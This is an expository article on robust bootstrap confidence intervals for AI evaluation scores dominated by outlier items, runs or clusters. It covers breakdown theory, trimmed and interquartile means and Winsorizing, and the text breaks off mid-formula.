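# Robust bootstrap confidence intervals for AI evaluation scores dominated by a few items or runs

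## Evaluation scores, their error bars and items that dominate them

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, scores its attempts and reports a summary, usually an average. Each question, task or prompt is an item, and each attempt at an item is a run. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the other causes of this variation. Results also come in clusters, which are groups of results that tend to succeed or fail together, such as several questions about one passage, all the bug fixes from one software project, or all the runs on one item.

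An error bar, or confidence interval, estimates how much an average score would vary with different items or runs. The usual ways of computing one work well when each result contributes a little to the score, but in some evaluations a few results dominate. For example, a single program that runs twenty times faster can double an average speed-up. In red-teaming, where testers attack a model to draw out behaviour that its developers want to prevent, nearly every success can come from a single family of prompts. Here, an outlier is any item or run that lies far from the rest, or that affects the score far more than the rest do, whatever the cause. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual values cannot move far, offers several ways to limit the effect of outliers. Whether limiting it is sensible depends on the outlier, which may come from a broken timer or may be what the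 evaluators were looking for.

### The score as a sample mean

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the model of an evaluation that much of the current advice follows. Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, treats the n items as a random draw from a much larger population of items that nobody has seen in full. The average over that population is the target, the quantity that the interval should contain. If x₁, …, xₙ are the item scores, their sample mean x̄ estimates the target, and its standard error is

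SE = s / √n, where s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

Here s is the sample standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an item's score from the mean. The standard error (SE) is roughly the typical distance of the sample mean from its target. For large n, the interval x̄ ± 1.96 SE contains the target in about 95% of samples, because by the central limit theorem the average of many independent scores with finite variance is approximately normally distributed. When every score is 0 or 1 and a share p of the items are successes, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that solves half of 100 items therefore has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

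When an evaluation runs the model several times on each item, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each item first, then computing the standard error across those averages. Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty from run-to-run variation. In one of Miller's examples, with pass/fail scores and item difficulty spread evenly over the whole range, a second run per item cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of items, and only adding more items reduces it.

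Clusters need a correction, because forty related items carry less information than forty unrelated ones. The clustered standard error is

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + C / n² ),

where C is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 from the plain formula. The gap was much smaller on another reading test, RACE-H (0.51 against 0.46), so the size of the correction is hard to guess without computing it.

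### The bootstrap and coverage

The bootstrap, which Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced, replaces the formula by simulation. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the procedure for a single sample, which for an evaluation runs as follows:

1. Take the n item scores.
2. Draw n scores from them at random with replacement, so that some items appear twice or more and others not at all.
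3. Compute the evaluation score from the redrawn set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 repetitions or more where accuracy matters.
5. Take the standard deviation of the recomputed scores as the bootstrap standard error, or read off their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% percentile interval.

The bootstrap uses the sample as a stand-in for the population, drawing thousands of samples from the one benchmark at hand because drawing thousands of fresh benchmarks is impractical. The recomputed scores centre on the observed score rather than the target, so they indicate how far off the estimate might be but cannot improve it. For a plain mean, the bootstrap adds little to the formula, because its standard error equals s/√n times √((n − 1)/n), a difference of under 3% at twenty items. Miller therefore considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the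 estimator is complicated. Its advantage is that the same five steps work for a median or a trimmed mean (the average after dropping a fixed share of the lowest and highest values), for which simple formulas are harder to find. Hesterberg warns that it may work poorly when a statistic depends on a small number of observations, a problem the next section discusses.

With clustered data, step 2 should redraw whole clusters. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios, each in two versions, and its bootstrap redraws scenarios while keeping the two versions together. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models defend people against AI-generated social engineering, uses 20 families of scenarios as its units. It states, more explicitly than most evaluations, that its intervals describe variation across those constructed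 families and are not a guarantee about deployment.

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains its target, and a good procedure for 95% intervals has coverage of 95%. Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, so in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of pass/fail evaluations with known success probabilities. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals also had too little coverage in small samples. The simulated scores were all zeros and ones, with no outliers, and the low coverage came from sample size alone.

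### One large speed-up among twenty

A small hypothetical data set shows what an outlier adds. A coding agent tries to make twenty programs faster, and the score on each is the speed-up ratio, the old running time divided by the new. A ratio of 1.0 means no change, 2.0 means twice as fast, and a negative ratio is impossible. The twenty ratios are

0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.05, 1.10, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.30, 1.35 and 21.

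Nineteen programs ended up about as fast as they began, with a mean speedup of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and one became 21 times faster. The table shows the results of the formulas above. Its last column uses the t-interval, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier (2.09 for twenty items) because s is itself an estimate.

| Data | Mean | s | Standard error | 95% t-interval |
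|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty ratios | 2.0 | 4.48 | 1.00 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| The nineteen ordinary ratios | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| All twenty, with 41 in place of 21 | 3.0 | 8.95 | 2.00 | −1.2 to 7.2 |

None of the programs has a speed-up close to the mean of 2.0, and the interval around that mean includes negative speed-ups. The ratio of 21 alone accounts for 95% of the sum of squares used to calculate s. The table's last row is stranger, because a better result on one program lowers the bottom end of the interval and makes the agent's average look less securely above zero.

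Suppose n − 1 scores are equal and one lies a distance D above them. That score raises the mean by D/n. The formula for s gives s = D/√n, so the standard error is also D/n. Because the standard error is multiplied by more than 1, the lower end of the interval falls as D increases, whether or not the large score is correct. With D = 20 and n = 20, the increase in the mean and the standard error both equal 1, which matches the first row of the table almost exactly.

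### Two possible targets

The interval from 0.9 to 1.1 is narrower, but that doesn't make it better, because it is for the core mean rather than the full mean. The full mean is the average over everything the evaluation samples from, including unusual items. The core mean is the average over the main body of items, with the unusual ones left out. In the example, the estimates from the sample are 2.0 for the full mean and 1.0 for the core mean.

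The full mean and the core mean can both be legitimate targets. A company that plans to run the agent on thousands of programs, and would benefit from an occasional enormous gain, needs the full mean. A programmer who wants to know what the agent will do for one ordinary program learns more from the core mean. If the 21 turns out to be a timing error, correcting it brings the two estimates close together, and the choice matters little. If the speed-up is real, an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 may have excellent coverage of the core mean and almost none of the full mean. A claim of 95% coverage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which mean is the target.

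The core mean also needs a rule that separates the main body from the rest. The gap between 1.35 and 21 makes that easy here. Real scores often thin out gradually, and then the rule becomes part of the definition. Dropping the top 5% of items gives a core mean with a different population value than dropping the top 25%.

### How a few results come to dominate

The outlier in the running example has a large effect because speed-up ratios have no upper limit. Costs and profits have no upper limit either. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent workloads, a session cost $9.70 on average but only $0.61 at the median. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each, so they accounted for at least 18% of the total cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software tasks and found a similarly long tail of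 expensive tasks. The most expensive run on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as another on the same task. A single extreme run may therefore make an item an outlier even after its runs are averaged.

Speed-ups also vary between runs. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) reports the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speed-up across repeated runs, which was 0.41 for one model and 1.09 for another. Two runs on the same problem therefore typically differ by a factor of about 1.8 for the first model and about 4.7 for the second.

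A scoring rule can turn harmless-looking results into scores on an unbounded, or nearly unbounded, scale. The benchmark SWE-fficiency divides the speed-up that an agent achieves on each of 498 tasks by the speed-up of an expert's solution. It then takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the ratios' reciprocals. A ratio close to zero has an enormous reciprocal, which the benchmark caps at 1,000, but one task at the cap still outweighs 498 tasks on which the agent equals the expert. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, audited eight submissions and found that the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. For the submission that used Claude Opus 4.5, one task carried 33.6%, and the published figures imply that removing it would raise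 the score from 0.225 to about 0.34. Chen and colleagues accept that heavy penalties for severe slowdowns are a reasonable design choice, but they are concerned that readers cannot tell from the score whether an agent is mediocre in general or failed badly on a handful of tasks. When they lowered the cap from 1,000 to 2, six of the eight submissions changed rank.

Pass/fail scoring prevents this kind of dominance. Changing one of n results from failure to success raises the success rate by exactly 1/n, and deleting one changes it by at most 1/n. GSO, another benchmark in the same audit, counts a task as solved only if the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. It has 102 tasks, so no task can move the score by more than 0.98 percentage points, however extreme its result.

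A cluster of attempts can dominate a success rate even when no single attempt does. Consider a hypothetical red-teaming exercise with ten families of attack and twenty attempts per family. One family succeeds every time and the other nine never do, so the success rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Each attempt is worth only half a point, but without that one family the rate would be zero. The plain standard error is 2.1 points and the clustered one is 9.5. The plain figure is appropriate only if the 200 attempts are independent, but here they effectively amount to ten observations, one of which is a success. Real benchmarks can be lopsided in a related way. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half of that benchmark's 500 coding tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and over 80% from five of its twelve projects. An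 agent that handles Django well will have a high score almost regardless of how it does on the smaller projects.

Some evaluations report a number from a fitted model instead of an average, and an item can dominate that number because its input value is far from the others. Suppose an evaluator fits a straight line to the scores on five tasks that take a human 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours. The average length is 6 hours, and the slope of the line is the sum of (length − 6) × score over the five tasks, divided by 250. The 20-hour task has a weight of 14/250, almost three times the size of the next largest. Statisticians call such an item a high-leverage point. An ordinary pass or fail on it is enough to tilt the line. Long tasks can have this effect on the time horizons reported by the evaluation organisation METR, which fits a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths.

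### Current advice and tools

Miller's recommendations include no procedure for outliers. The relevant condition is finite variance, which gives little protection against them in practice. Any benchmark with a maximum possible score satisfies it, and the twenty speed-ups would too if they came from a population with an upper limit, however high. The speed-ups fail the other requirement, a large number of items. The number needed depends on how rare and how extreme the unusual items are.

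*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, distinguishes two targets. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to them. This distinction is separate from the choice between full mean and core mean. If the target is the fixed benchmark, the program with the ratio of 21 certainly belongs to it, and the only uncertainty is how much its ratio would vary from run to run. If the target is programs in general, the uncertainty is mostly about how often such programs occur, and one case in twenty provides little evidence about their frequency.

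NIST also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each item's difficulty alongside each AI system's ability, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, the difficulty estimates can help identify problematic questions. The announcement describes no trimmed or otherwise outlier-resistant interval. Because accuracy is the share of correct answers, extreme values can't distort it, but dominant clusters can.

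The Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) takes a table of item scores and returns intervals and significance tests. For pass/fail scores it includes intervals designed for proportions, which a later section covers. For continuous scores it offers the percentile interval and the BCa interval, a variant that adjusts the endpoints for bias and skewness. For clustered data it redraws whole clusters. Chandrahas applied it to the published results of nine models on the multiple-choice test MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. The library has no trimming, no Winsorizing (replacing the most extreme values by the nearest value that is kept) and no check for dominant items. A similar package, *evalstats*, is slightly better suited to data with dominant items. It compares means by default but has the median as an option,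 and with three or more runs per item it redraws items first and then runs within them. On the twenty speed-ups the median is 1.03, close to the core mean. For the same data, *evalci* would return a bootstrap interval for the full mean, and the user would have to look at the individual scores to discover that one program was responsible for nearly all of the interval's width.

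## Why outliers distort the bootstrap, even with a trimmed mean

When the bootstrap redraws the twenty speed-ups, each draw has a 1-in-20 chance of picking the program with the ratio of 21, so a resample can contain that program several times. The number of copies, K, has a binomial distribution with twenty draws and probability 0.05. The other ratios average 1.0, so a resample with K copies has a mean of about ((20 − K) × 1 + K × 21)/20 = 1 + K.

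### Lumps in the resampled means

The table shows how often each number of copies occurs and how it affects the mean. The last column is for a trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest of the twenty values.

| Copies of the 21 | Share of resamples | Typical mean | Typical trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 38% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6% | 4.0 | 3.2 |
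| 4 or more | 1.6% | 5.0 or more | 4.4 or more |

The resampled means form separate clusters around 1, 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation within a cluster is only about 0.04, so almost no means fall between clusters. The 95% percentile interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.0. Its lower end comes from resamples without the 21, and its upper end from resamples that contain it three times.

This interval is better than the t-interval of −0.1 to 4.1 in one respect, which is that it includes no negative speed-ups, because every resampled mean is an average of observed ratios. Its lower end also doesn't move when the outlier grows. If the outlier were 41 instead of 21, the lumps would be at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the interval would be 0.9 to 7.0.

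But lumps make the endpoints jump as the confidence level changes. The upper endpoint is about 3.0 for an 80% interval, 4.0 for both a 90% and a 95% interval, and 5.0 for a 98% interval. A reader can't see the lumps from the two endpoints of a single interval. A histogram of the resampled means would show them, and statisticians have used such histograms to detect outliers.

The lumps are correct if one program in twenty really does speed up 21-fold, because fresh samples of twenty programs will then contain zero, one, two or three such programs with just these frequencies. But the bootstrap treats the 5% rate as known, when it rests on a single case. A standard exact interval for one success in twenty is about 0.1% to 25%. If every unusual program reached 21, the full mean could lie between about 1.0 and 6.0, so the percentile interval is too short at the top. The BCa interval, which *evalci*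 offers, uses more extreme quantiles when the data are skewed. For these twenty ratios it would run from about 1.0 to 6.0.

A sample can also miss the outliers, and then resampling cannot produce them. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learning algorithm, DQN, that fails badly in about 5% of its training runs on a simple navigation task. A sample of ten runs contains no failure about 60% of the time. In the paper's example, all ten runs went well, and the percentile interval was too optimistic and missed the true average. According to the paper, about twenty runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, but at a 5% failure rate, a sample of twenty runs still contains no failure 36% of the time.

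### Bootstrapping a trimmed mean

Dropping the lowest and highest of the twenty ratios gives a trimmed mean of 1.02, which would be the same if the 21 were 41 or 4,100. But the bootstrap trims each resample separately and removes only one value from the top, so when a resample contains two copies of the 21, one remains in the average.

*Breakdown Theory for Bootstrap Quantiles* (Singh, 1998) opens with the example of a sample of twenty values, one of them an outlier, and a trimmed mean that drops 5% (one value) from each end. The trimmed mean of a resample excludes the outlier only if the resample contains it at most once, which has probability 73.6%. In the other 26.4% of resamples, the outlier enters the average.

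For the speed-ups, a resample with three copies of the 21 keeps two of them after trimming, so its trimmed mean is about (2 × 21 + 16.3)/18 = 3.2, where 16.3 is the typical sum of the sixteen ordinary ratios that remain. The 97.5th percentile falls near the top of this lump, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.3, around an estimate of 1.02. If the 21 were 41, the estimate would not change, but the upper end of the interval would rise to about 5.5.

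The interval is hard to defend for either the core mean or the full mean. It is far too wide for the core mean, since the nineteen ordinary programs alone gave 0.9 to 1.1. It happens to include the sample's full mean of 2.0, but the method isn't designed to estimate the full mean.

### Singh's formula

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that, if altered, can push the estimate arbitrarily far. Singh extended the idea from the estimate to the quantiles of its bootstrap distribution, which are the endpoints of a percentile interval. Suppose that at least c outliers, all on the high side, are needed to carry the estimate off to infinity. For a mean, c is 1. For the trimmed mean above, c is 2. The breakdown point of the bootstrap quantile at level t is then

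b(t) = the smallest p = m/n for which P(Bin(n, p) ≥ c) ≥ 1 − t,

where m is a whole number of outliers in the sample and Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent draws, each with probability p.

If a sample of size n contains m outliers, each bootstrap draw picks one with probability m/n, so the number of outliers in a resample is binomial. A resample's estimate breaks when that number reaches c. A share 1 − t of the resampled estimates lie at or above the quantile at level t, so the quantile breaks once that share of the estimates has broken. For the upper end of a 95% percentile interval, t is 0.975, so broken estimates in only 2.5% of resamples are enough to break it. The same argument applies to the lower end when the outliers are on the low side. Singh defines the breakdown point of a two-sided interval as the smaller of the breakdown points of its two ends.

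Applied to twenty values, the formula gives the following.

| Estimate | Outliers that break the estimate | Outliers that break its 95% percentile interval | Resamples broken by that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 64% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 2 | 1 | 26% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% off each end | 3 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Trimmed mean, 15% off each end | 4 | 2 | 13% |
| Interquartile mean | 6 | 3 | 6.7% |
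| Median | 10 | 6 | 4.8% |

Trimming 10% from each end removes two values from the top. The running example has only one outlier, but it still breaks the interval. Protecting the interval from a single outlier requires trimming at least 15% from each end.

The interquartile mean (IQM) of twenty values drops the five lowest and five highest and averages the middle ten, so it tolerates five outliers. Its percentile interval tolerates only two, because a resample can draw the same outlier more than once. With two outliers in the sample, 1.1% of resamples contain six or more, which is below the 2.5% that a 95% interval excludes at each end. With three, the share is 6.7%. The original twenty speed-ups have one outlier, and their IQM is 1.02, with a percentile interval of about 0.9 to 1.1. If two of the twenty programs had reached 21, the upper end would be about 1.2. If three had, it would be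 about 3, while the IQM itself would stay close to 1.

Singh concluded from the formula that it is better to start from an estimate with a high breakdown point and to avoid extreme quantiles. For example, a 99% interval for the IQM of twenty values breaks with two outliers, rather than the three needed to break a 95% interval, because its upper end breaks when only 0.5% of the resampled IQMs do.

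The problem fades in larger samples. For an estimate with breakdown point b, the formula is approximately

b(t) ≈ b − z(t) × √(b(1 − b)/n),

where z(t) is the normal quantile, 1.96 for the upper end of a 95% interval. The gap between the estimate and its interval therefore shrinks with the square root of n. With 100 values, the IQM breaks at 26 outliers and its interval at 18. With 1,000, the interval breaks when about 22% of the values are outliers, against 25% for the IQM itself.

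Breakdown means that the estimate can go to infinity, which is impossible on a benchmark with a maximum score. The formula still gives the number of resamples in which outliers enter the average, but the range of the scores limits how far they can move it. The formula also assumes that the quantiles are fixed in advance, whereas in methods such as BCa they are set using data that include the outlier. Hu and Hu (2000), in *A note on breakdown theory for bootstrap methods*, studied several of these more refined methods and concluded that the breakdown point has to be worked out case by case.

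### Why the bootstrap standard error is more fragile

Many evaluations report a bootstrap standard error, the standard deviation of the recomputed scores, instead of a percentile interval. This standard error is about 0.76 for the trimmed mean of the speed-ups and 0.98 for the ordinary mean, so trimming the outlier reduces it by less than a quarter.

In theory, a single bad value among n can break the standard error, however robust the estimate. With the median of twenty values, for example, a resample could contain the 21 ten or more times, which would make its median far too high. The probability is about one in 90 million, and a percentile interval ignores events this rare. But a standard deviation averages the squared deviations of all possible resamples, so a large enough outlier can still make it arbitrarily large. Ghosh, Parr and colleagues found a related failure in large samples: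 the bootstrap variance of a median may not converge to the correct value unless the population's tails satisfy a mild condition, which any score with a maximum and a minimum meets.

With twenty items, one of them an outlier, the outlier distorts the median in about one in 90 million resamples. Such a resample almost certainly won't appear among 10,000, so the simulated standard error of the median will look sensible. But with only five runs, one of them an outlier, the outlier becomes the median in 5.8% of resamples, and with three runs it does so in 26%. Both figures exceed the 2.5% tail cutoff of a 95% percentile interval, so at these sizes that interval fails as well.

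Averaging over resamples is dangerous in other procedures for the same reason. Werner (2022), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, gives an example in which 45% of the data are outliers and the estimator can withstand any proportion below 50%. About 82% of resamples of size 100 contain few enough outliers for the estimator to work, but an average over 100 resamples will almost certainly include at least one on which it breaks down.

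### The interquartile mean for reinforcement learning

The best-known use of a bootstrapped trimmed mean in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Training is expensive, so researchers often report only three to ten runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined common benchmarks, including a set of Atari video games. Researchers usually rescale scores on these games so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, James Bond, which alone adds at least 0.9 to an average over 55 games. Many researchers reported the median across games to avoid this, but the median depends so little on the size of the scores that an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

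Agarwal and colleagues recommended the IQM as a compromise. With M tasks and N runs on each, it pools all M × N scores, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. They computed the confidence interval with a stratified bootstrap, which redraws N runs separately within each task and keeps the tasks fixed.

Stratifying removes much of the difficulty that Singh described. Take a hypothetical benchmark of 26 games with five runs each, and suppose that four games give extremely high scores on every run. The IQM drops the top 32 of the 130 scores. Under the stratified bootstrap, every resample contains exactly 20 extreme scores, and the IQM drops them all. If the bootstrap redraws whole games instead, a resample can contain an extreme game several times. About 9% of resamples contain seven or more copies of extreme games, and so at least 35 extreme scores, which is often enough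 to break a 95% interval.

Redrawing runs suits a claim about this fixed set of games, while redrawing games suits a claim about similar games in general, a distinction NIST draws. Agarwal and colleagues suggest redrawing tasks when only one or two runs per task are available, and when they did this on the Atari games, the intervals became much wider. Language model evaluations often have many items, few runs on each and a claim that extends beyond the items tested, so the stratified scheme's protection against extreme tasks does not carry over to them.

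### Interval width and coverage with few runs

Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games. Intervals for the IQM were much narrower than those for the median, which were still wide at 50 runs. In one test, the researchers compared an algorithm with itself after raising one set of scores by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer using the IQM, which was also less biased. For one algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

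They tested coverage on an algorithm with 200 runs per game, taking the score from all 200 as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. Percentile intervals for the IQM and the median had good coverage from about ten runs per game and did better than the alternatives, including BCa. With three runs per game, the percentile intervals were too narrow.

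Much of the shortfall arises because the bootstrap makes intervals for a plain mean too narrow by a factor of √((n − 1)/n). This effect is usually small, but it becomes serious here because n is the number of runs per task, and adding more tasks does not correct it. The factor is 0.82 for three runs and 0.95 for ten. With three runs, a nominal 95% interval for a mean over many tasks would therefore cover the true mean about 89% of the time. Pooling tasks still helps, because the distribution of an average over many tasks is smoother. Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games 30 were not enough.

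These results concern coverage of the IQM on a fixed set of games. They don't show that the interval contains the full mean. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends the IQM mainly for summaries across many environments, where some tasks are trivial and others nearly impossible. Within one environment, the runs it drops may be the important ones. A few of the DQN agents in the paper's experiments learned to jump off a cliff immediately every time, and an IQM over runs would leave them out.

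Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, kept the mean for this reason, because they wanted the score to reflect how reliably an algorithm works. To establish the true values, they ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen classic environments. They then drew 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes and computed percentile bootstrap intervals. When they weighted every environment equally, they concluded that trustworthy intervals required at least 100 runs per algorithm and environment. Several differences could explain why this is more than the ten runs above. The mean is sensitive to rare failures that the IQM drops, the benchmarks differ, and Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct simultaneously, which pushes the endpoints to more extreme quantiles.

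In newer simulations aimed at language-model evaluations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods for means of pass/fail, continuous and 1-to-5 scores, using artificial distributions and subsets of real benchmark results. With fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases, and Arawjo strongly advises against using them at that size. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, kept its coverage on continuous and 1-to-5 scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. The simulations covered only intervals for the mean of scores with a fixed range, so they do not show how a bootstrapped IQM would perform on such data. No published coverage test seems to exist for the IQM when the bootstrap resamples language-model items rather than training runs.

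### Current use

The IQM with bootstrap intervals is now standard teaching in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it alongside the mean, the median, and performance profiles, which plot the share of scores above each threshold. A profile still shows the outliers, but one extreme run can change it by at most 1/(M × N) at any threshold.

The method is also used in other fields. evaluma's *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, a software tutorial, applies it to GeoBenchV2, which tests 14 image models on 19 data sets, many of them satellite images. Ranking by IQM instead of the mean moves one model from sixth place to third and another from seventh to fourth. In the tutorial's artificial example, one model does very well on three of eight data sets and poorly on the other five. A 25% trimmed mean drops the model's two highest and two lowest scores,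 which leaves one of the three good results, but the model still falls from second place to last. The example's intervals use three runs per data set, the number at which Agarwal and colleagues found percentile intervals too narrow.

*TRACER* (2026), a study of language-model agents, reports the IQM of token use with 10,000 resamples, stratified by difficulty tier instead of by task. An unusually high token count can therefore appear several times in a resample of its tier, and whether it enters the average depends on how many similar observations there are. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how far chatbot answers exceed the length they need. Because a few answers are extremely long, it reports medians, with percentile intervals from resampled prompts. Singh's formula supports that choice when there are enough prompts. With 100 prompts, about 40 would have to be extreme before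 the upper end of a 95% interval could become arbitrarily large. The paper also summarises its intervals in the symmetric ± form, while noting that intervals for medians can be lopsided. For the trimmed speed-ups, that form would change the interval from 0.9 to 3.3 into 1.0 ± 1.2, which includes negative speed-ups that the percentile interval excludes.

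## Resampling schemes that limit outliers

Trimming protects the average of the twenty speed-ups but not its bootstrap interval, because some resamples contain more copies of the outlier, 21, than the trimmed mean drops. Several schemes address this by changing the data before resampling, the chance of drawing each value, or the calculation done on each resample.

A simpler fix changes only how the recomputed scores are summarized. *Robust bootstrap procedures for the chain-ladder method* (2017), a paper on insurance reserves, describes the statistician Stromberg's proposal to measure the spread of these scores by their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median. A minority of distorted resamples then has little effect on the standard error. But the MAD doesn't provide quantiles, so a percentile interval needs a different fix.

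### Winsorizing before resampling

Singh proposed Winsorizing the data first. For a trimmed mean, the steps are:

1. Choose the share α that the trimmed mean drops from each end, and a share δ, preferably smaller than α, to Winsorize at each end.
2. Replace the lowest δ of the scores by the lowest remaining score, and the highest δ by the highest remaining score.
3. Draw n scores with replacement from the altered data and compute their trimmed mean.
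4. Repeat step 3 thousands of times and read off the percentiles.

With α = 10%, the trimmed mean of the speed-ups drops two ratios from each end and equals 1.02. With δ = 5%, Winsorizing changes one ratio at each end, so the 21 becomes 1.35 and the 0.65 becomes 0.70. A resample may still draw the twentieth program three or four times, but each copy now counts as 1.35. The 95% percentile interval for the trimmed mean is about 0.92 to 1.12, compared with about 0.9 to 2.3 without Winsorizing.

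The Winsorizing fraction δ should be smaller than the trimming fraction α, so that Winsorizing alters only scores that the trimmed mean would usually drop. Singh proved that when δ is smaller than α, the chance that Winsorizing changes a resample's trimmed mean falls exponentially as n grows. When δ equals α, the difference is of order (log n)/n, which is still small compared with the sampling error of order 1/√n. If δ is larger than α, the altered scores enter the average in most resamples, and the interval becomes too short.

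The scheme fails when there are more outliers than it Winsorizes. If two of the twenty programs had reached a ratio of 21, replacing the highest ratio with the next highest would have changed nothing. An evaluator therefore has to choose δ large enough to cover the largest plausible number of outliers, and α has to be at least as large as δ.

### The standard error of a trimmed mean

A trimmed mean also has a standard error that requires no resampling:

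SE = s_w / ((1 − 2α)√n).

Here s_w is the standard deviation of all n scores after Winsorizing the same share α that the trimmed mean drops. For the speed-ups with α = 10%, the two lowest ratios become 0.75 and the two highest become 1.30, so s_w = 0.190 and the standard error is 0.190/(0.8 × √20) = 0.053. The usual multiplier comes from the t-distribution with n − 2g − 1 degrees of freedom, where g is the number of scores dropped from each end. Here g = 2, so the multiplier is 2.13 and the interval is 0.91 to 1.13.

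Applying s/√n to the sixteen ratios that remain after trimming gives a standard error of 0.040, which is a quarter too small because it ignores the dropped scores. A dropped score still affects the trimmed mean, because its position determines which other scores are dropped. If the last program had scored 0.5 instead of 21, trimming would have removed the 1.30 and kept the 0.70, giving a trimmed mean of 0.98. Winsorizing preserves this effect, since it counts the 21 as a high score without counting how high. The factor 1 − 2α accounts for the smaller number of scores in the average.

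The same error can arise when analysts remove outliers and then apply standard formulas to the rest. *Contributions to the Theory of Robust Inference* (Salibián-Barrera, 2000) gives an example with 21 daily measurements from a chemical plant. A rule based on a robust fit removed four of the days. An ordinary regression on the other seventeen gave almost the same coefficients as the robust fit, but its standard errors were about 5% smaller because they did not include the uncertainty about which days to remove.

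### Trimming before resampling

Another option is to remove the extreme scores before resampling instead of replacing them. Singh describes this for the median. The evaluator drops a share δ from each end and draws from the remaining scores, but each resample contains only

m = n(1 − 2δ)²

scores. The reduction is necessary because trimming packs the remaining probability more tightly around the median. The density there rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2δ), and the standard error of a median is inversely proportional to the density. Drawing fewer scores adds back the lost variation. An evaluator who trimmed a quarter of the scores from each end, and then drew as many scores as were left, would get an interval about 29% too short. The formula requires half as many draws, or a quarter of the original n.

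Dropping one of the twenty speed-ups from each end leaves eighteen, and each resample has m = 20 × 0.9² = 16.2, or about sixteen, draws. The median is 1.03, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.13. The ordinary bootstrap gives the same interval because a single outlier among twenty scores is almost never the median of a resample. Trimming first would matter with more outliers or fewer scores, but with few scores m can become very small. For example, trimming a quarter of twenty scores from each end gives m = 5, and the medians of five draws take only a few distinct values.

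The formula for m applies to the median, and other estimates would need other corrections. Singh preferred Winsorizing, which keeps the resample size at n.

### The fast and robust bootstrap

In *Bootstrapping Robust Estimates of Regression*, Salibian-Barrera and Zamar (2002) fit a robust estimate once and reuse its weights in every resample. They developed the method for regression, where robust estimates can take a long time to compute. In *Globally Robust Inference*, Adrover, Berrendero and colleagues give a simpler version for a single average.

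Start with an M-estimate T, which solves

Σ ψ((xᵢ − T)/σ) = 0,

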